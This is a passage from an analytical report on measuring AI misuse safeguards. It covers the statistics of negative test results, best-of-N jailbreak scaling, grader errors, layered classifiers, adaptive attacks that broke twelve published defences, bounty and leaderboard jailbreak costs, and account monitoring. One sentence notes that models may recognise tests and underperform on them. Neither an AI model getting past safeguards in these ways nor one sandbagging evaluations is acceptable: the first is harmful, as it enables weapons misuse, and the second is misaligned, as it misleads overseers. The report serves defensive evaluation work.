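In the middle row, the test will probably record no successes, although an attacker with 1,000 attempts is more likely than not to succeed. Testers need about 58 times k trials without a success to be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. For 1,000 attempts, that is 58,000 trials. At $10 each, the average price of AISI's longest cyber runs, they would cost $580,000 for a single task.

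The formula can overstate the danger when attackers can't easily recognise a success, as in laboratory work, or when repeated attempts would expose them. It can also understate the danger because it holds p constant, while an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may raise p.

### Attempts that resemble one another

Test prompts are rarely independent, because many often come from the same template. If a model refuses one, it will probably refuse the others from that template. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred prompts then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound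 rises from 1 to about 3.4 per cent. The correction is approximate, but this kind of correlation always makes a clean result more likely by luck.

Sampling the same prompt several times creates a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four failures among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of harmful answers, which is what matters to someone using the model.

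Correlation between attempts also reduces what an attacker gains from repeating a request. If one request in 1,000 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 0.1 per cent, and an attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 1,000 times still has only a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be 63 per cent.

Real models fall between these extremes. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 automated attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 per cent of the requests when asked once in plain words. The attack succeeded on 41 per cent within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. If every request had been equally easy, the success rate would have reached 99.5 per cent after 1,000 attempts. It rose much more slowly because the attack succeeded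 on the easy requests early, leaving the hard ones.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the results to the formula −log(S) = aN^(−b), where S is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded after N attempts, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. In this power law, each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(S) by the same factor. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break, which is the more dangerous direction for an error.

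These results are from older models, and they counted even incomplete answers as successes. Later work has focused on why success grows this way. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the power law comes from averaging. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the simple formula. The average over many requests falls more slowly if enough of them have a very low success rate per attempt. One model, Llama 3 8B, lacked this tail of very hard requests and did not follow a power law.

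Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They made 100 attempts at each request and predicted the success rate after 1,000. They assumed that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and their predictions missed by 1.66 points on average. The simpler method of putting each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k missed by 12.04 points on average. It predicts that a request that failed all 100 times will never succeed, because the observed rate is zero.

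Under their statistical model, the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is estimated from the data. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40 per cent of its previous value. An AI model that withstood 80 per cent of requests through 100 attempts would then withstand only 32 per cent through 1,000. The number of attempts can also change which attack is the most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

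Long extrapolations remain risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. At very large N, growth appears to become faster and exponential, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the datasets. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly every request in a small set except the hardest, the curve describes that request more than any general law.

### Forecasting a failure that nobody has seen

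A model that refuses two requests may have come much closer to answering one than the other, but a pass or fail mark doesn't record the difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures it by estimating an elicitation probability for each query, which is the chance that the model gives the harmful answer to that query. The estimate can come from sampling many answers or, with less computation, from calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

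They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. To illustrate the pattern they expect, suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), or one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^(−3). The exponent has halved from 6 to 3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^(−1.5), about 3 per cent, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have 10^(−0.75), about 18 per cent. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer, but its elicitation probabilities would still have shown that the risk was growing with the number of queries.

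Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried this method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72 per cent across all their settings for this measure. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the riskiest, were too low 72 per cent of the time.

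A tenfold error in either direction is large when the forecast is near a trigger. If the forecast is 1 per cent, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. An attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate, and would almost certainly succeed at the higher. Even so, an uncertain forecast is more useful as a warning than a set of trials with no recorded successes.

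The larger limitation is that Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Their forecast therefore applies to an attacker who sends more queries of the same kind, and cannot account for a new kind of attack. They suggest using real traffic to keep the forecasts up to date, which would help with gradual changes in what people ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, propose simulating a model's deployment before release, because most evaluations provide little information about how often a behaviour will occur.

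### How much a negative result should change a belief

A bound on p does not by itself give the probability that a model is dangerous, which also depends on how likely the danger was before the test. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 models are over the threshold, so the prior probability is 30 per cent. If the test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of the others, it misses 90 dangerous models and clears 630 harmless ones. Of the 720 models with a negative result, 90 are dangerous, or 12.5 per cent.

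The negative result reduces the risk from 30 to 12.5 per cent, but one cleared model in eight is still over the threshold. If the test caught 40 per cent of dangerous models, it would miss 180 of them, and the risk after a negative result would be 22 per cent. If it caught 10 per cent, it would clear dangerous and harmless models equally often, so a negative result would leave the risk at 30 per cent.

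The catch rate falls when attackers have more resources, even if the test stays the same. Suppose these attackers could also cause the harm with 200 of the 700 models that weaker attackers could not exploit. The test flags only 10 per cent of those 200, because it did not detect the ability that the stronger attackers can draw out.

| | Original attacker | Better-resourced attacker |
|---|---|---|
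| Dangerous models out of 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Dangerous models caught | 210 (70%) | 230 (46%) |
| Dangerous models missed | 90 | 270 |
| Harmless models cleared | 630 | 450 |
| Risk after a negative result | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The same 720 models pass in both columns, with the same scores, but three times as many of them are now dangerous.

A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. With the original attacker, a second negative result from an independent test of equal quality would cut the risk from 12.5 to about 4.5 per cent. If both tests use the same weak harness and miss the same models, the second result doesn't reduce the risk any further.

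### When a benchmark can be evidence of safety

The strength of a negative result is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result if the model is dangerous divided by the chance if it isn't. In the example with the original attacker, this is 30 per cent divided by 90 per cent, so a negative result cuts the odds of danger to a third of what they were. Kaur calculates the same ratio for passive benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts, to find out when a negative result is informative.

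The calculation compares the possibility that a model produces harmful answers at a rate p with the possibility that it does so at half that rate. It assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. After n prompts without a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 0.1 per cent and none of them produces a harmful answer, the ratio is 0.77, which barely changes the odds. The table gives the number of prompts without a harmful answer needed to change the odds more.

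| Harm rate p | To halve the odds of the higher rate | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

When a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, seeing no harmful output can't halve the odds of a harm rate below about one in 72,000 relative to a rate half as high. Kaur does not claim that models help with weapons this rarely, because nobody has measured the rates well. The comparison with half the rate makes the test look somewhat weak. Comparing with a model that never produces the harm would take about half as many prompts, but a benchmark a hundred times too small would still be far too small.

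Kaur uses the same mathematics to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether. When harmful answers are fairly common, it is surprising for a test to find none. At a rate of 1 per cent, finding none in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer would.

How far the odds must fall depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, a developer should release only when the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to 100. In the 1,000-model example, the odds start at 3 to 7, so a negative result would have to cut them about 43-fold rather than threefold. To do that with the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch nearly 98 per cent of dangerous models.

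The audit in Kaur's paper covers eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If the true harm rate is 1 per cent, seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of seeing no harm below 5 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a test with AdvBench would still show no harm 59.4 per cent of the time, and all eight suites fall short of the 2,995 prompts needed to meet the 5 per cent limit. The audit checks the suites' size, not their quality. It assumes the harm rates, and the suites measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

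Few benchmarks report results in a form that supports such calculations. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to pass and fail rates, treat those rates as calibrated probabilities and ignore how severe the failures are.

Even a huge benchmark only tests a model on prompts like the ones in it. A model could fail on a kind of request that is rare in the benchmark but makes up almost all of an attacker's traffic. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no limit on the harm rate in real use without some assumption about how the test prompts relate to real ones.

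### Counting an adaptive campaign as one trial

Adaptive red-teaming can find such requests, but its trials have to be counted differently. An expert who sends 100 prompts, revising each in light of the last answer, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial rather than 100. Each further trial needs a different person or a fresh random start, with no information shared between trials. If ten campaigns all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 26 per cent. Few developers could run 300 campaigns, since each may take skilled people days or weeks.

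A single campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding against a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of one failed campaign is therefore (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match this at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent.

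If q0 is 85 per cent instead, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than that single failed campaign. A red team that almost always succeeds, whatever the model, usually does so for reasons largely unrelated to the danger in question. So a high attack success rate alone does not show that the red team's failures are informative.

To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. The password-locked models described earlier can serve this purpose. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The estimate will still be too high if the new model recognises tests and underperforms on them while the reference model does not.

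### Graders that misread the answers

These calculations all assume that every answer is scored correctly. Developers usually leave the scoring to other language models, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such graders are wrong. MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first plain and then with known jailbreaks. The share of answers graded unsafe rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent.

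On 859 answers that people had labelled, the grader judged 16.4 per cent of the hazardous ones safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as hazardous. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to keep the first kind of error low, which tends to increase the second. Suppose that t is the true share of hazardous answers and that the error rates are the same everywhere. The measured share would then be:

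0.836t + 0.379(1 − t)

Even if no answer were hazardous, this formula would give 37.9 per cent. Both published figures are far lower, so the grader must have made errors at different rates in the main benchmark than on the labelled answers. The labelled answers came from only 15 requests and a partly different set of attacks and models, and they may have been harder to judge. Whatever the reason, nobody can use these error rates to correct the 18.65 per cent, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating such figures as precise.

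If a grader misses successful attacks at random, the upper bound on the success rate rises only slightly. After 300 apparent failures, a grader that misses 16.4 per cent of successes raises the bound from 1 to about 1.2 per cent. The effect is much worse if the grader always misreads a certain kind of answer, because more trials then repeat the mistake. Maple and colleagues excluded one type of attack from their results after finding a limitation in the grader.

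False flags become a serious problem when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are hazardous and the grader makes errors at the rates found on the labelled set. It would flag about 8 of the hazardous answers along with almost 3,800 safe ones. People can sort through the flagged answers, as Hughes and colleagues did by hand, but they would still miss the hazardous answers that the grader passed as safe. Human judgement also has limits. Nine reviewers agreed closely on whether 40 of the MLCommons answers were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but a single reviewer labelled the other 819.

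## Safeguards under repeated attack

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability may still release the model if its safeguards keep users away from that capability. The release then depends on premise 5, that the safeguards hold against attackers who adapt. This premise has mostly been false against skilled attackers. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Systems differ in how much an attacker needs to break them, so a developer has to show that breaking its safeguards takes more time, skill or money than the attacker described in its policy has.

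### How the layers work together

Developers add other safeguards to the refusals trained into a model. Anthropic's plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, published in October 2024, describes four more layers. Access controls decide which customers get the standard safeguards and which vetted partners get looser ones. Classifiers check requests and answers during the conversation. Other classifiers examine conversations more slowly afterwards, and in one version of the plan, a cheap model scans them and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to block them.

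*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system for checking conversations as they happen. One classifier checks the user's requests, and another checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. The request classifier also blocks attempts to get around the answer classifier. Developers write rules defining harmful and acceptable content, then train both classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules.

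*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor to an older system that was vulnerable because it judged answers in isolation. The new system judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Classifiers that need little computing power screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The full system uses one fortieth of the computing power of the paper's baseline classifier and refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic. A low refusal rate is important because a developer could stop nearly all biology jailbreaks by refusing every question about biology, but this would also turn away students and doctors.

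Suppose a model's refusals stop 90 per cent of a list of known attacks, the request classifier stops 90 per cent of the rest, and the answer classifier stops 90 per cent of what remains. Only one attack in 1,000 then gets through. That is strong protection against someone who picks an attack at random and gives up when it fails. But an adaptive attacker keeps looking for an attack that works and then reuses it, so the layers protect the model only until the attacker finds one.

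Layered safeguards also can't block misuse in traffic that doesn't pass through them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A malicious contractor would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

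### From fixed lists to adaptive attacks

A fixed list of published jailbreaks is the easiest way to test safeguards, but developers can read the same publications and may have trained the model on those attacks.

Anthropic added a classifier to its model Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 after a reported jailbreak led to the model's suspension. F5's *Adversarial Tales* cites Anthropic's figure that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests, though it also flags some legitimate coding requests. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who knows about the fix and changes the technique.

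*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the two models. It used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three other models checked every apparent success. The models resisted most attacks and blocked nearly all of those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded kept revising their approach.

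Fixed lists also miss failures that develop over a conversation. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that a model may refuse a request at first and grant it after several follow-up questions. The company recommends having a second model play the user and reply to each answer, and failing the tested model if any of its responses is inappropriate.

Researchers learned the same lesson earlier from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Many researchers proposed defences and reported success against existing attacks, but others soon broke those defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore called for anyone proposing a defence to test the finished design against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat that particular defence.

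It also recommended scoring a defence by the best attack on each image, rather than by the single attack that works best overall. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether these evaluations were adequate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They circumvented all 13 of the defences they selected from leading machine-learning conferences. Under the new attacks, most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate than an undefended one.

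Almost all of the original researchers had tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others designed their attack around a goal that did not correspond well to fooling the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. The value of a developer's statement that it has tested its safeguards adaptively therefore depends on how much effort went into the test, and the people who built a defence are tempted to stop when their own attack fails.

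### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated this exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work, drawing on three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

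| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign, StruQ | 100%, 96% and every case tested |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
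| A check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. These low rates did not predict how the defences would perform once the attacks changed. Automated attacks on MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with it.

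Attacks still got past combined filters, although Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Many of the successful inputs looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless inputs.

These results don't directly give a failure rate for a commercial model's safeguards. Many of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Misuse triggers mainly concern jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Most of the filters were also small, and the automated attack on them had access to the filter's confidence in each decision, which ordinary customers can't see.

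Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how many resources that would take. By their standard, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. But that defence might still stop the attacker described in a developer's policy, who may have a science degree and a laptop. A misuse trigger therefore also needs evidence about the resources required to break the defence.

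### Trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic invited the public to attack its first constitutional classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, participants had to pass eight levels by getting an answer at each to a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak.

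The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers withstood most participants, but some volunteers defeated them within eight days for a modest prize. AISI says the system withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack.

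The successor did better. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a demanding standard for a successful attack, since one that got seven such answers would not count.

Even so, the new classifiers could have produced this result without being any stronger than the old ones. If attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, as with the first system, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, the trial is compatible with a rate as high as one success every 570 hours or so. These figures are rough because the two campaigns had different participants and rules. The new classifiers' lower computing requirements and refusal rate are easier to establish than any gain in strength.

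The hours people need to find a jailbreak are also a poor guide to what automated attacks can do. AISI has since developed a fully automated method for finding universal jailbreaks that needs no inside access, and believes it is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The method also defeated a classifier used by OpenAI. An attacker with a tool like this would need computing time and a way to avoid account bans, but not thousands of hours of human work.

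### The time an expert needs

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, that time rose about 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

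Safeguards have improved, but developers have concentrated on a few dangers. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says his team needs only about 10 minutes to get past safeguards on requests outside the areas that companies defend most heavily. The time also varies between companies, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to five hours for others. A release decision therefore can't rely on a 40-fold improvement in a different area or on another company's result.

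AISI needed only six hours of expert red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). At the time, AISI considered GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test that version. The reported result covers only jailbreaks that had already been found, so it doesn't show whether another six hours of red-teaming would have produced a new one.

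AISI's times apply to specialists who break safeguards for a living. A novice might take far longer to find a universal jailbreak, or never find one, but could reuse one that someone else found. The time an expert needs is therefore more relevant to a misuse trigger than the time an average user would need.

### What FAR.AI found for $58

Those campaigns used different attackers, questions and definitions of success, which makes it hard to compare companies. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with the same attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

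The test used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats. Timm and colleagues first ran each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped those that succeeded on fewer than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and then on the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain.

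| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, although none was tailored to a particular model. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $24. These figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Still, the software only combined and tested techniques that were mostly public, and the two weaker models failed so often that a more exact estimate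 would hardly change the conclusion.

A newer model is not always safer than its predecessor. The expert-designed attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so, and random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall. A developer that relied on the older model's results, or only on the biology results, would have missed this.

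Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers at once, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke every combination of filters they tried. Both can be right, because layers can greatly increase the effort a jailbreak takes without making it impossible. That increase is harder to estimate from a test in which the strongest models never failed.

### What "none found" means

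None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so by the rule of three we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.3 per cent of such attacks are universal jailbreaks. If the sample is representative of the more than 100 million possible combinations, some 300,000 of them could still work. The estimated cost of over $14,000 is a lower limit only for someone who searches in the same random way, and a better method might find a jailbreak for much less.

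Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, so their test is a very large version of the fixed list, although the combinations are new and harder to patch one by one. Failing the test is a serious problem because the attacks are cheap and other companies already defend against them, but passing shows only that a model resists common attacks that don't adapt. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor and says that a model without a universal jailbreak on it "is not certified secure".

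The two kinds of test gave different results for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it either, using random and expert-designed attacks, but AISI's experts had found one in six hours before the model's release. OpenAI changed the safeguards in between, so the two organisations may not have tested the same defences. Still, OpenAI could not have known from the fixed test alone whether it had made the model safe from AISI's experts or only from the jailbreak they reported.

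The automated grader may also have missed some successes. On 600 answers labelled by people, it missed 23.6 per cent of the true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failures. At those error rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98 per cent of requests for the grader to record 75 per cent. In biology, where the grader missed 33 per cent of true jailbreaks, even an attack that always succeeded would score only 67 per cent. The grader did identify universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, so its errors can't have been spread so evenly. But attacks probably had to succeed on more than 75 per cent of requests to count as universal, which makes a count of zero less reassuring.

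An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. A method that works on half the requests doesn't count on the leaderboard, but it could be enough for someone stuck on one step. This may explain why Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day, down from 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall's company, 0DIN, sells AI security and may use a looser definition than FAR.AI. It also tested Fable 5 in June, before Anthropic added the new classifier. The decline is consistent with other evidence that Anthropic's safeguards are improving.

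An attacker who can use any of the four models can pick the one with the weakest safeguards. If Grok 4.5 can provide the same help as Fable 5 for $58, Fable 5's stronger safeguards don't prevent the harm. Strong safeguards are therefore most valuable on the most capable model, which may be able to help with things that the others can't.

### Automated attackers and bounty hunters

Developers need to find jailbreaks before outsiders do. An update from 19 October in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that attacked the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system's results with those from bug bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other.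 It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

This is one of the few direct tests of whether a developer's testers can match outside attackers. It also suggests that automation has advanced quickly. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues a year earlier, one automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded on all of them. The tasks were different, but Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

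However, Anthropic set the goal, built both the classifiers and the system that attacked them, and judged the results, and it has yet to publish the more detailed account. A win could mean that the system got a complete answer where the best human got nothing useful, or that both got most of the way and the system's answer was slightly more detailed. If the system could see the classifiers' internal scores, it also had an easier task than the bounty hunters. The 24 pairs are not independent trials, because the same eight questions appear three times and one technique may have worked on many of them. An outside group could settle much of this by grading both sets of submissions without knowing which came from people.

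Bounty hunters are also an imperfect stand-in for the most dangerous attackers, such as state-sponsored teams, which could spend far more than the bounty pays. Beating the bounty hunters shows that Anthropic's testers have caught up with one group of outsiders, which is valuable, but it provides little evidence about how they compare with the most dangerous group.

If the result is accurate, a system can do months of bounty work in two days, and it would be just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic may have advantages that outsiders lack, but AISI has already shown that an automated attack can work without inside access. A developer that estimates an attacker's effort from human red-teaming hours may therefore be overestimating how much effort an attack now takes.

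### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

One reply to all these results is that a jailbreak may damage the model's answers. Getting a model to comply is not the same as getting correct help, and AISI cautions that its own measure doesn't cover whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić and colleagues, measures the loss. They start with a model that can answer a set of questions, make it refuse them, and then jailbreak it. Some of the questions are ordinary mathematics problems, so checking the answers requires no dangerous knowledge. The jailbreak tax is

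(B − J)/B

where B is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly and J is the share it answers correctly once a jailbreak has succeeded. If a model falls from 90 to 60 per cent, it has lost a third of its ability, and the tax is 33 per cent. Failed jailbreaks don't count towards J, so the measure separates the quality of the answers from the difficulty of getting them.

If jailbreaking a model makes its answers much less accurate (a large "jailbreak tax"), some apparent failures of safeguards would be less serious. The loss of accuracy would protect best against novices in biology, who often can't tell a correct protocol from a plausible but wrong one. It would protect less against hackers, who can run the model's code, see that it fails and ask again.

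Relying on this protection is risky, though. The tax differs from one jailbreak to another, and an adaptive attacker can choose the one that reduces the model's performance least. The tax also has to be large to bring a strong model below a threshold. If a model scores 80 per cent on a test whose trigger is set at 50, the tax would have to cut its score by more than 37.5 per cent. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. They did not measure accuracy themselves, so their $58 is the cost of an answer that complies with the request but may be wrong.

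Red-teamers can avoid much of the uncertainty by judging the content of the answers. Cunningham and colleagues did this by comparing the detail in each answer with the detail an undefended model would give. On that measure, the defence succeeds if a jailbreak ruins the answer. A detailed answer can still be wrong, so experts would also need to check it.

### Catching the attacker afterwards

Another reply is that a jailbreak need not lead to harm if the developer notices it in time. Someone looking for a jailbreak usually sends many suspicious requests first, and the developer can ban the account. Once staff know about a successful jailbreak, they can retrain the classifiers against it, and Anthropic's plan allows them to change the model's instructions until the new classifiers are ready. The campaigns described above mostly measured how many answers the attackers obtained, not how many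 accounts they would have lost, so they may overstate what a real customer could do.

Detection works best against attackers who need help for a long time. If monitoring catches 5 per cent of harmful sessions, each independently of the others, an attacker who needs one session will go undetected 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker who needs 60 sessions to develop a weapon has less than a 5 per cent chance of finishing undetected. Even fairly poor monitoring could therefore stop a long project, provided the developer can connect the sessions and acts before the attacker has learned enough to continue alone.

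The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. The slower monitors are language models too, and a jailbreak that hides the harm from the first classifiers may also hide it from them. In that case, the attacker's sixtieth session is no riskier than the first. Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts, or develop a jailbreak on one account and use it on another. And if the dangerous help fits into one answer, the attacker still has it after the account is banned.

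Privacy also limits detection. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", meaning it does not keep their data. It acknowledges that doing this for everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. The company finished an internal review of the problem in March 2026 but decided in May not to set a new public goal, saying it was already working on better retention practices for certain future models. After coordinated attempts to use its models for espionage, Anthropic also set a target of automating its investigations of attacks by January 2027. Faster investigations would shorten the time an attacker has with a working jailbreak, but only where the company has kept the conversations.

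## Harm assembled from harmless-looking requests

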